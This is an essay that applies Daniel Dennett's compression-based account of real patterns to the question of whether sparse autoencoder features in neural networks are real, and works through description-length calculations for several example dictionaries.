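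These are good objections to the strong feature hypothesis, and a realist can accept both of them. The variables in a privileged set don't have to be meaningful to people. If anything, the loop counter supports realism, since a reverse engineer could miss it. The variables don't have to be single directions either, as the angles in the modular addition network show. A realist can also admit that some of what a network does, like the chess program's preference, is a product of its variables and not itself one of them.

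The realist also need not claim that different networks converge on the same variables. Networks trained on modular addition from different random starts learn different frequencies, which is consistent with each network having its own correct set. The realist can also concede that SAEs are a poor tool for finding the variables. Bushnaq and colleagues turned to the weights because they wanted the network's mechanisms and thought that dictionaries of activations were missing them.

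A realist must hold that the correct set of variables is unique, up to changes that make no difference, such as reordering the variables or turning the axes of a plane. Six latents for colours and shapes differ from nine latents for their combinations by more than such a change. If both sets described a network equally briefly, reproduced its computation equally well, and predicted the effects of every intervention equally accurately, only an analyst's purpose could favour one of them, and realism would be false of that network. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there is an "entire space" of equally good decompositions, which would also count against realism in this way if its members differ in more than trivial ways.

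## Dennett's account of when a pattern is real

Two sets of variables might both describe something real, even if only an analyst's purpose can decide between them. Daniel Dennett developed a position of this kind long before anyone applied it to features. In *Real Patterns* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1991), he asks whether people really have beliefs.

Many philosophers thought that beliefs must either exist in the way viruses do or be fictions that neuroscience will replace. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and nobody will find one by taking a planet apart, but physicists and engineers rely on it all the time. The comparison didn't settle much, because some of his critics thought centres of gravity were obviously fictions and others thought they were obviously real.

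Dennett replied that anyone can define such points. One of his examples is his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it is useless. He used the idea of a pattern to try to explain what makes some abstract objects worth taking seriously.

### Six frames of dots

Dennett wrote a program that printed six pictures, which he called frames A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black squares with gaps between them. Dennett named this pattern "bar code". The program also added random noise, which we can treat as a chance that each dot has the wrong colour. The squares are easy to see in frame D, where that chance is 1%, but impossible to see in frame F, where it is 50%.

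Dennett wanted a test that didn't depend on eyesight, so he considered how much information it would take to send a frame to someone else. The sender can always use the bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. For frame D, sending the rule for bar code and a list of the few dots that break it takes fewer bits. He counts a pattern as real if the data have a description "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that has no description much shorter than itself.

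The cost of listing the exceptions depends on how cleverly the sender does it. Giving the position of one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits. Frame D has about nine exceptions, so this method costs 90 bits. With the 90 exceptions in frame B, it costs 900 bits and saves nothing. A better method is for the sender and receiver to agree on a numbered catalogue of all possible sets of exceptions. There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine dots from 900, so an entry number for frame D takes only about 70 bits. In general, if each of $n$ dots has a chance $p$ of being wrong, the best code needs an average of about

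$$n\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. $H(p)$ is the binary entropy, the average amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when the chance of "yes" is $p$. For the six frames, this gives the following costs.

| Frame | Noise rate | Expected exceptions | Bits to list them | Bits left for stating the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
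| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The last column matters because the sender must also state the pattern. Frame F leaves no room to state it, so bar code is not a real pattern in F, even though the same program printed all six frames. Dennett accepts this result because he finds the phrase "indiscernible pattern" close to self-contradictory. On his account, whether a pattern is real depends on the data, not on the process that produced them.

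Frame E is a closer case because it leaves only 77 bits for stating the bar code rule. A compact code could state the rule in that space, but an English sentence typed at eight bits per character would run out of room after nine characters. With so little data, whether the pattern counts as real can depend on the language used to describe it. The choice of language matters less with more data because the sender states the rule only once. A frame with a hundred times as many dots and the same noise would leave more than 7,600 bits for the same rule.

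Dennett requires a description to belong to a general system that can describe any frame. This rules out calling each frame by its letter, which would take only a few bits. There are $2^{900}$ possible frames, and naming them all takes names as long as the bit map. Compressible frames are rare. Fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the bit map, because there are too few descriptions that short to cover more.

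A real pattern can also go unnoticed. If someone converted frame B into symbols that each stand for four dots, the stripes of ten would begin and end in the middle of symbols, and a reader would probably see only a jumble. The pattern would still be there, since the data would be as compressible as before. What people notice also depends on what they know. Expert chess players can memorise a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse with randomly placed pieces.

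### How Jones and Brown both get rich

The criterion allows the same data to contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series like frame E. Jones bets on bar code and expects to lose about a third of the time. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones regards as noise, and uses a much more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown therefore thinks bar code is a mere appearance. Jones replies that if it were an illusion, he would have lost all his money betting on it.

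Suppose Jones and Brown each place one-dollar bets at even odds. Jones makes 34 cents per bet on average and Brown makes 90. But if Brown's rule is so slow to apply that Jones can place three bets for each of Brown's, Jones earns $1.02 for every 90 cents Brown earns.

We can also compare their rules by compression. Over 900 dots, Jones's exceptions take 823 bits to encode and Brown's take about 258. Brown's complete description is therefore shorter unless his rule takes at least 565 bits more to state than Jones's. In a given language, which description is shorter depends on the data and the two rules, not on either man's interests.

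Interests matter when someone chooses which rule to use. Brown's is better if mistakes are dangerous, and Jones's if there is little time to calculate. Gładziejewski (2025) makes the same distinction in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*. How well a program captures a regularity is not "up to the observer", but the user's aims and limits determine how much detail and accuracy are worth the effort.

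One of Dennett's examples shows why it is worth checking the arithmetic before calling two descriptions equally good. He scores rules for the string 0110111001101110 by adding the length of the repeated part to the number of digits the rule gets wrong, so lower scores are better. Repeating 01 eight times scores 2 + 10 = 12, and repeating 01101111 twice scores 8 + 2 = 10. Two rules he doesn't list tie at 8. Repeating 10 eight times scores 2 + 6, and repeating 01101110 twice scores 8 + 0 because it reproduces the string exactly.

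The choice between a short, sloppy rule and a long, exact one looks like a matter of taste here only because the scoring counts one bit per error but no bits for locating the errors. Specifying which six of the sixteen digits are wrong takes about 13 bits, so the sloppy rule should score about 15, which makes the exact rule clearly better.

Sometimes people don't want an exact copy. Frames A and C differ in hundreds of dots, but for many purposes both are bar code with 25% noise. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later collection of Dennett's essays, points out that randomness is easy to compress if one only wants to reproduce this kind of statistical regularity, since one can model coin tosses by tossing a coin. A sender who wants the receiver to print something *like* frame A can therefore leave out the 730 bits of exceptions.

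Dennett thinks scientists make such choices all the time, as when engineers use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate. In animals, some of these choices are the result of evolution. An insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants.

Jones and Brown don't disagree very deeply, though, because Brown's rule includes the stripes that Jones relies on and adds to them. The case would be harder if two people each described a good pattern that the other left out, and Dennett discusses such a case at the end of the paper.

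### Gliders and chess players in the Game of Life

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his account from dots to beliefs. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, each cell changes or stays the same depending on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it is on at the next tick; otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the whole future of the grid without error.

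Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that changes shape over four ticks, then returns to its original shape one cell further along a diagonal. Cells only turn on and off, so nothing on the grid has actually moved, and a few ticks later the glider has none of its original cells. Another shape, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

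These objects make prediction much easier. After 400 ticks on an otherwise empty grid of a million cells, a glider will be 100 cells further down and 100 further across. Calculating that cell by cell would take 400 million updates. The shortcut is slightly risky when the grid contains other live cells, because any in the glider's path can destroy it.

One can build a general-purpose computer out of gliders, eaters and similar parts. By one estimate, a version that could also reproduce itself would need about $10^{13}$ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Such a computer could play chess. An observer who knew this could ignore the cells and gliders and predict its next move by working out what a good player would do. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. It treats a system as an agent with beliefs and goals, and predicts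 that the system will act sensibly in light of them. We use it on one another, as when we easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them. It would be hopeless to predict this by tracing the light to their eyes and the signals along their nerves.

Patterns in the dot frames shorten the description, but talk of gliders in Conway's Game of Life reduces the amount of calculation. The starting grid and Conway's rule already determine everything that will happen, so together they are a very short and perfectly accurate description of the grid's whole history. Talk of gliders can hardly make that description shorter. Dennett's paper thus uses "efficient" to cover both brevity and speed, and a description can have one without the other.

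### The range of views from Fodor to Churchland

Dennett places his view of beliefs among those of four other philosophers.

| Philosopher | What beliefs are |
|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | Structures in the brain, like sentences in an inner language |
| Donald Davidson | Real states that more than one scheme can describe equally well |
| Daniel Dennett | Real patterns, which rival schemes can describe in conflicting ways |
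| Richard Rorty | Patterns that exist only in the eyes of the beholders |
| Paul Churchland | Nothing real, only posits of a theory that neuroscience will replace |

Fodor thinks of behaviour much as we might think of frame A. In his view, we see a rough pattern because a clean process in the brain produces it and various accidents then obscure it. He thinks beliefs would not be real if there were no clean process.

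Dennett replies with a second set of frames. He scatters black dots around five centres, which gives bars with blurred edges. He then repeatedly picks a narrow window, three dots high, at random and changes every dot in it to the majority colour. After enough rounds, the picture has sharp-edged bars much like those in the first set, although no step drew a sharp edge. A sharp pattern in behaviour is therefore poor evidence for an equally sharp structure in whatever produces it. Similarly, nobody expects to find the principles of aerodynamics written inside a bird's wing, even though the wing conforms to them.

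This shows that someone who rejects the idea of sentences in the brain can still explain why talk of beliefs works. It doesn't refute Fodor. There might be such sentences after all, and Dennett says only that belief in them goes beyond the evidence.

Dennett answers Rorty by comparing everyday psychology with astrology. Both have many followers who see patterns everywhere and encourage one another to see them. But people make money from astrological patterns only by selling them, not by betting on them, whereas we successfully rely on what we think others believe whenever we arrange to meet. Dennett allows that Churchland could turn out to be right, since neuroscientists may find a better pattern. A sufficiently detailed account of the brain would surely predict some things that talk of beliefs misses. But it might be so cumbersome that it was hardly better than a bit map, which would give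 people little reason to switch.

### Two interpretations of Ella

Dennett's disagreement with Davidson matters most to whether there is always a single correct description. Davidson agrees that two people could describe someone's beliefs in different but equally good ways. He compares this to measuring temperature. Air at 0 degrees Celsius is also at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody thinks this makes temperature unreal.

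Dennett thinks the analogy is too reassuring because two interpretations of a person, unlike the two temperature scales, can lead to different predictions. He supposes that Brown and Jones have each worked out what Ella believes and wants, and that their accounts are similar overall but differ in detail. They make a hundred predictions about her and agree on eighty. On the other twenty, each is right ten times, with no regularity in who is right that either could use to improve. Both can do much better than chance, and their records are equally good.

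The disagreements might be serious. In Dennett's example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett denies that Brown must have understood her better if she does, because Jones can treat the failure as noise, just as Brown does after wrongly predicting whether Ella will order steak or lobster. There could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in her behaviour and no deeper fact about which of them gives her real beliefs, so the choice between them would be a practical one.

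An interpretation can still be plainly wrong. Someone might insist that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, because she was lost in a fantasy, and so on. In terms of compression, each excuse lengthens the description but explains only one event. Dennett claims that two interpretations could remain tied for a long time, and that nothing guarantees one will eventually prove better, but he doesn't show that such a lasting tie ever occurs.

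One objection is that evidence from Ella's brain in the last moments would have favoured Brown. Dennett agrees, but says that anyone who uses it has stopped interpreting her as an agent and started predicting her as a mechanism. Such evidence could show what she was about to do without showing that Brown's overall account of her beliefs was right. This reply will not persuade Fodor, who thinks that beliefs are structures in the brain and that a good enough scan could therefore reveal which ones she had. So the claim that there is no deeper fact depends on Dennett's earlier case against Fodor, which showed only that Fodor's view is unnecessary.

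### Removing redundant patterns

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to use Dennett's idea as a general account of what exists in every science. In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, they worried that his criterion let in too many patterns and made their reality depend on how much noise an observer would tolerate. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, quotes the conditions they added. A real pattern must be "projectible", meaning that it supports predictions beyond the data in which it was found. It must also have an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map, where logical depth is, roughly, how long a computer takes to produce the data from their shortest description. Finally, it must not already be predictable from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

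The last condition rules out arbitrary combinations, such as a glider and an unrelated group of flashing cells on the other side of the grid treated as one object. The pair is perfectly predictable, but anyone who tracks the glider and the flashing cells separately can already predict everything the pair will do, so there is no reason to count it as a further thing.

McAllister objects that the conditions refer to what a "physically possible device" could compute, which assumes some knowledge of physics when the aim was to find out what the world contains. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to begin without assumptions. Ladyman and Ross don't hope to do that, since they think philosophers should take their picture of the world from the sciences.

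He also argues that the conditions allow at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason for this except convenience. But a pattern that takes less work to use excludes another only if it makes the other predictable. Jones's stripes don't help to predict the regularity that Brown found in the noise. Brown's rule does predict the stripes, but it takes more work than Jones's. Both patterns therefore meet the conditions, and Dennett could accept these without giving up his claim that several patterns can be equally real. Dennett could also answer the worry about observers. Tolerance for noise affects which pattern someone should use, but bar code is just as real in frame A for a person who can't tolerate any errors.

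### Evidence from more than one source

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model of science in other ways. The grid has an obvious bottom level, the cells, and gliders show up only there. Real objects show up in several independent kinds of data, which Ladyman calls triangulation. Scientists accepted atoms once different experiments in chemistry and physics gave matching values for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. They proposed moving continental plates to explain rocks and fossils, but accepted them only after finding matching evidence in the magnetism of the ocean floor.

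Dennett's criterion can accommodate much of this if we apply it to all the data together. Imagine that a hypothesis takes 100 bits to state and saves 60 bits in each of three sets of data. Stating it takes more bits than it saves in any one set, but it saves 80 bits overall. A hypothesis about atoms is valuable partly because a chemist and a physicist can both use it. The criterion's answer then depends on which data we include, so a pattern that looks real in one experiment may not count as real in a wider body of evidence, and vice versa.

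The lack of a bottom level need not be a serious problem, because "shorter than the bit map" only has to mean shorter than some stated, more detailed description. When physicists describe a gas by its pressure and volume, for example, the more detailed description is a list of its particles. The comparison still makes sense even though those particles have parts of their own.

Ladyman also denies that gliders and eaters really cause anything. Dennett has a good answer. He thinks that to find a predictive pattern is to find a causal power, because changing the pattern makes a testable difference to what happens next. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the colour of the letters will affect the crowd much less than changing what passers-by understand the sign to mean, so we should explain the sign's effect by its meaning.

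### Getting the data back

Tyler Millhouse (2021) raises another objection in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*. Dennett notices that high-level models are much simpler than detailed ones, and treats them as compressed versions of the detailed behaviour. Millhouse argues that data scientists' practice complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

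In the dot frames, the rule and the list of exceptions together reproduce every dot, so their total length can be fairly compared with the length of the bit map. Data scientists who choose models by how well they compress data add up the same two lengths. "She wants a coffee" is a very short description of a person, but its shortness doesn't show that it compresses anything. Recovering the motions of all her molecules from it would also take a list of exceptions, which nobody has and which would be enormous.

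A defender can make the more modest claim that talk of beliefs compresses a record of actions, such as ducking, rather than a record of molecules. If people duck 95% of the time when someone throws a brick at them, a good code can record what happened on a hundred occasions in about 29 bits, compared with 100 bits for a plain list of yeses and noes. Any model that predicts better than chance allows some saving of this kind.

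This answer creates a new problem because someone has to decide which movements count as ducking. As the Santa Fe Institute explains in a summary of Millhouse's later work, compressibility alone is not enough, since scientists often have to interpret complex data before looking for patterns in them. With enough freedom to interpret, one can find any pattern anywhere. For example, I could claim that the weather plays chess by pairing a thousand successive weather reports with the moves of recorded chess games.

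Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, therefore proposes a different criterion. A physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of the system as having it. The weather fails this test because the program would have to contain the whole list of pairings. The chess computer in the Game of Life could pass, since one scheme for reading groups of cells as moves would work in game after game. The criterion amends Dennett's account, and Millhouse presents it as keeping that account's flexibility while making it more firmly realist. In a 2026 interview with the University of Arizona, he still defends real patterns against the view that all scientific models are useful fictions.

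### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister draws a more radical conclusion, that if any pattern is real then all of them are. He starts from the fact that one can write any set of data as the sum of any pattern and a remainder:

$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x) = B(x) + R_B(x) = \dots$$

Scientists often divide the same data into pattern and noise in several ways. The sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is some 150 metres higher near Iceland than near Sri Lanka because gravity is uneven. It is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, for reasons that include tides and currents. Each of these patterns is noise to someone studying another. Astronomers once ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight, and a later researcher used them to study how ozone levels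 had changed.

McAllister argues that because the world causes the data as a whole, something in the world must cause each part into which we can divide the data. He infers that there is no objective line between pattern and noise. The step from the whole to its parts is doubtful, because a total can have causes even if some of the numbers we could add up to reach it do not. For example, a bank balance of £7 is the sum of £100 and −£93, but this gives us no reason to think that anyone deposited £100.

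McAllister also argues that compression can't pick out the real patterns. Suppose one pattern has a cause and another has none. By changing the other influences on an experiment, we could produce new data that the second pattern compresses better, even though the cause of the first is still at work. McAllister takes this to show that compression is an unreliable criterion. Dennett would say the verdict should change, as it does between frames D and F, because he is asking which patterns are in the data, while McAllister is asking which patterns are evidence of a distinct structure in the world. McAllister's argument does show that compression alone can't answer his own question.

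Petersen (2023) gives the best reply on Dennett's own question in *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations*, which responds to an earlier version of the argument. A pattern must still compress the data when the description includes the remainder. We can write frame D as a chequerboard plus corrections, but a chequerboard disagrees with bar code on half of the dots. The corrections alone would take about 900 bits, so the chequerboard is not a pattern in D. This limits noise to the point where the description is as long as the bit map, which answers McAllister's complaint that any such limit would be arbitrary. Most ways of splitting up the data give descriptions longer than the bit map.

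Petersen also explains how several patterns can be real at once without competing. A record of temperatures in one place contains a daily cycle, a yearly cycle and a long-term warming trend. He calls the simplest program that achieves the best possible compression of the record the proper explanation. A pattern is a partial explanation if knowing it shortens that program's description. Suppose one pattern saves 40 bits of the description and another saves 30. If together they save 70, they complement each other perfectly. If together they save only 40, the second is redundant. Petersen scores such pairs on a scale from 0 for perfect partners to 1 for perfect competitors, so these two patterns would score 0.5 if they saved 55 bits together.

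This suggests that one description, the best compression, may be privileged after all, even though no general method can find it. That is plausible for temperatures, since the best compression would include both the daily and yearly cycles. It helps less with Ella, because the shortest description of everything she does might be about her nervous system and not mention beliefs. Neither Brown nor Jones could then use it to show that he was right about what she believed.

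## Features as real patterns relative to a purpose

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than a full listing. This test is easier to apply to neural network features than to beliefs, for which he devised it. Millhouse objected that "she wants a coffee" can't count as a compressed record of someone's molecules, because nobody has the list of corrections needed to recover the molecules' motions. With a neural network, a researcher can record every activation, write down a dictionary of features, and measure the exact error in each reconstruction.

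On the pattern view, a dictionary is a scheme for describing activations. Its latents are real patterns if the scheme gives a shorter description, even after we add the bits needed to specify the dictionary, and if it also works on activations that weren't used to build it. By the same test, a single latent is a real pattern if the description would be longer without it. The latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary that never became active fail this test, because including them only makes the description longer.

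Several dictionaries can pass the test for the same network. A pattern theorist says that each describes something real, and that our purposes determine which one to use. The best argument for this view is that it explains both why dictionaries describe activations on new text far more briefly than they could if they reflected only an analyst's habits, and why different settings still give different dictionaries that all seem orderly. Biologists are used to this situation. Williams and colleagues point out that a neuron's firing is a simple event in an account of a brain circuit and a complicated process in an account of ion channels, and that neither account is the only real one.

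Goedecke's *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* applies the range of views in Dennett's paper to the concepts researchers find in models. A follower of Fodor thinks each concept has its own counterpart in the weights. For Davidson and Dennett, the concepts may have no such counterparts, but they are "real enough" because they help us predict and control the model. A follower of Rorty thinks only their usefulness matters and that it is a mistake to ask whether they are real. A follower of Churchland thinks they aren't real and that later research will replace them.

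Applied to features, Fodor's position is realism, and Rorty's and Churchland's are two kinds of deflationism. A pattern theorist needs a stronger claim than that a feature is real enough because it is useful. A latent may be useful to one researcher and useless to another, but it saves the same number of bits for both.

### Counting the bits in a sparse autoencoder

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked out how to count these bits. They imagine using an SAE to send activations to a friend. The sender passes on the decoder once. After that, the sender only has to say, for each activation, which latents are active and how strongly. The friend's copy must be accurate to within an agreed tolerance. If $L_0$ latents out of $D$ are active on average, and each strength takes $B$ bits, an activation costs at most about

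$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, since it takes $\log_2 D$ bits to pick out one latent.

They applied this to an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The SAE has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. Identifying the active latents and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes about 1,405 bits per token, while sending the activation's 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376. Encoding the dictionary's directions at that precision takes about 134 million more bits, but the savings per token make up for this after about 34,000 tokens, far fewer than the hundreds of millions on which analysts often train SAEs.

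Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extreme dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one latent is active for each text. They report that this takes 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives about 2,006. That is still more than 1,405, and it excludes the bits needed to specify the dictionary itself, which has more than $10^{600}$ entries.

The comparison with the plain list is slightly unfair, as they acknowledge, because the SAE's copies capture only 93% of the variance. A sender who wanted exact copies would have to send corrections too. If the errors are spread evenly and follow a bell curve, capturing 93% of the variance shortens each number by $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07)$, or about 1.9 bits. Over 768 numbers, that saves about 1,470 bits, barely more than the 1,405 bits the code may require. This SAE therefore saves many bits only for someone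 who can tolerate its errors.

Interpretability researchers want more than brevity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand the contents. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require what they call independent additivity, which means that we can understand each latent separately and need nothing further to understand several together. Without it, we might have to study combinations of latents too, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has over 300 million pairs, more than anyone could study.

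They tested the approach by training SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits and comparing those of different widths and sparsity levels that had the same reconstruction error. In narrow dictionaries with many active latents, the latents looked like small fragments of digits. In very wide ones with few active latents, they looked like whole digits from the training set. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share, although the method was given no information about strokes.

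### Three colours and three shapes

The network that represents three colours and three shapes shows how we can use data to choose between dictionaries. We can describe its activations with six latents, two active at a time, or with nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

Suppose first that all nine combinations are equally common. With six latents, the sender names a colour and then a shape, which takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 = 3.17$ bits. With nine, the sender names a combination, which takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. The smaller dictionary takes fewer bits to state, so it gives the shorter total description however many inputs there are.

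Now suppose that half of the inputs are blue squares and the other eight combinations share the rest equally. A good code uses short names for common things, so naming the combination takes an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + 8 \times \tfrac{1}{16}\log_2 16 = 2.50 \text{ bits.}$$

With six latents, blue has a probability of 5/8, and red and green have 3/16 each. Naming the colour then takes 1.33 bits. Naming the shape takes the same number, so the total is 2.66 bits.

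| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Dictionary, at 1,000 bits per entry | 6,000 bits | 9,000 bits |
| Bits per input, combinations equally common | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Bits per input, half of them blue squares | 2.66 | 2.50 |

The larger dictionary takes 3,000 more bits to describe but saves about 0.16 bits per input, so it gives a shorter total description after about 19,000 inputs. The 0.16 bits is the mutual information between colour and shape, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the two are related at all, the nine latents eventually make up for the extra 3,000 bits, though this may take an enormous number of inputs, and if they are unrelated this never happens. A sparsity penalty favours nine latents whether or not colour and shape are related.

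The result also depends on the code. The sender needs 2.66 bits when coding colour and shape separately. A sender who names the colour first, and then uses a shape code that depends on the colour, needs only 2.50 bits with six latents and keeps the smaller dictionary. But then nobody can read the shape without first reading the colour.

Ayonrinde and colleagues instead code each latent separately, as if any combination of latents could be active, which ignores the fact that an object has only one colour. When all combinations of colour and shape are equally common, their method takes 5.51 bits to describe an object with six latents and 4.53 with nine, so the nine-latent dictionary gives the shorter description even though colour and shape are unrelated. Which dictionary gives the shorter description therefore depends on what information the receiver already has and which latents people should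 be able to understand separately.

Their method works better for features that can occur in any combination. Imagine two such features, each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, or three latents: one for each feature alone and one for both together. The three latents always give a lower L0. But if the features are independent, describing the two latents takes 0.938 bits per input and describing the three takes 0.954, so splitting is wasteful. If the features instead occur together on 5% of inputs, the three latents take only 0.859 bits. Description length thus gives a reason to accept some feature splitting and reject the rest.

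It can also justify keeping a general latent alongside more specific ones. If a quarter of inputs concern birds and another quarter concern other animals, separate latents for the two groups take 1.62 bits per input to encode. A nested code records whether the input concerns an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird, which uses 1.50 bits. But the nested code activates more latents, so it incurs a larger sparsity penalty.

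Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved a related result: under the standard training objective, an optimal latent is never active only when another latent is. An SAE trained this way can't have one latent for animals and another for birds that is active only when the animal latent is, even if the network represents both. So finding latents for several kinds of consent in such an SAE, but none for consent in general, is poor evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

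### From memorised cases to shared variables

There are often more than two reasonable levels of description. Suppose a vision model classifies pictures as showing a red egg, a blue egg, a red cube or a blue cube, and we have its activations for twenty pictures. We could describe the activations with two variables, colour and shape, with four latents, one for each kind of object, or with twenty latents, one for each picture. All three descriptions can reproduce the model's answers on the twenty pictures.

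We can't use the twenty-latent description to predict anything about the next picture. Dorrell showed that as dictionaries get wider, they tend towards this kind of description, splitting categories until every direction in which the data lie has its own latent. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, compares such a catalogue to the number system invented by Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character with a perfect memory. Funes gives every number its own name, which defeats the purpose of a number system. Separate entries are appropriate, though, where a model has memorised facts. A model can't work out celebrities' birthdays from a rule, so an accurate description has to list them.

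The four-latent description is useful for testing. Programmers often divide a program's possible inputs into classes that it should treat alike, then test a few inputs from each. If the model's activations are similar for all red eggs and clearly different for blue cubes, a tester can check a few pictures from each of the four classes instead of every picture. If the model works with colour and shape as separate variables, the two-variable description lets us predict what will happen when we change the colour in an activation and leave the shape alone.

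We can't always get from one description to another without losing something. If the model represented only colour and shape, the four kinds of object would lie at the corners of a parallelogram:

$$\text{red egg} - \text{red cube} = \text{blue egg} - \text{blue cube}$$

Suppose, though, that blue eggs in the pictures are usually furry and that the model represents this too. The point for blue eggs then moves off the plane that contains the other three. A latent for blue eggs captures this move, which the two variables can't. But they still capture what red and blue eggs have in common, which four separate latents leave out. Each description captures a regularity that the other misses, so this is closer to Dennett's case of Ella than to the bets of Jones and Brown.

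### Where purposes come in

An analyst's purposes affect the choice of data. A latent for consent to surgery may be worth including in a dictionary trained on hospital records, and a latent for consent to tracking in one trained on web pages. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly fail them as the test data become less similar to that data. So anyone who calls a dictionary good should specify the inputs for which it is good.

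The analyst's purpose also determines how much error is acceptable. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow an analyst to measure error by the distance between an activation and its copy, or by how much worse the model predicts text when the copy replaces the activation. The choice can change which dictionary is best, since a small error in a direction that later layers rely on may worsen predictions more than a large error elsewhere.

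How to label even a single latent also depends on the analyst's task. Smith used SAEs to study how small language models handle relative clauses, and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents had more specific roles in the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset. "Plural noun" may be the right label for someone explaining the grammar, but too vague for someone who wants to know what the latent responds to most. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying dictionaries of several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

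Whether two latents are the same feature depends on what one compares. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish similarity of direction, of activity across inputs, and of effect on the model's output. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for consent, and another has three latents that divide its activity equally between them, without overlap. Even if all four have exactly the same direction, each of the three scores only 0.58 for similarity of activity with the consent latent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0 with the other two.

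Once someone has fixed the data, the tolerance and the code, they can calculate which dictionary gives the shorter description. When the combinations are equally common, the nine latents for coloured shapes don't give the shorter description, even if an analyst prefers them. Most dictionaries one could write down would give a longer description than a plain list of numbers.

Counting the bits needed to describe the scheme itself also rules out patterns that the analyst has supplied, such as chess games that someone might claim to find in the weather. Goedecke warns that a sufficiently sophisticated probe may likewise seem to find a concept in a very simple model when the concept is only in the probe. If we also have to describe the probe, we can see where the information comes from.

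### Whether the network uses the pattern

Realists can accept all of this and still object that a good summary of a network's activations may not describe what the network computes with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps, and not just its outputs, match the model's. An SAE finds regularities in activations, but many of these regularities may come from the text or images the network processed. It might give blue squares their own latent because they are common in the data, even if every later layer reads colour and shape separately.

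A dictionary's categories can also be too narrow. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a possible dictionary with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, which may be the category that affects the model's behaviour.

Experiments with artificial data support the objection. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), SAEs trained on data generated from a known dictionary reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none of 200 attempts recovered the whole dictionary.

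Better training wouldn't necessarily help. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied which dictionary is best when there are more concepts than latents. Under their simplifying assumptions, with three concepts and two latents, replacing a latent for "pepper" with one for "salt and pepper" lowers the error whenever pepper occurs with salt more often than without it. Their calculation leaves out the length of the dictionary's description, but both dictionaries have two entries, so including it wouldn't change the result. The best dictionary of this size then mixes concepts that were separate in the process that produced the data.

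A pattern theorist should concede that a pattern in a model's activations may not be a pattern in its computation. Goedecke gives the example of a person who can't recognise German verbs. A mind-reader who knew German could find some complicated pattern in the person's brain that appeared whenever the person saw a German verb, because the brain responds to the letters. The person would still lack the concept of a German verb. Goedecke therefore advises against trusting a pattern in a model unless strengthening or weakening it changes the model's behaviour.

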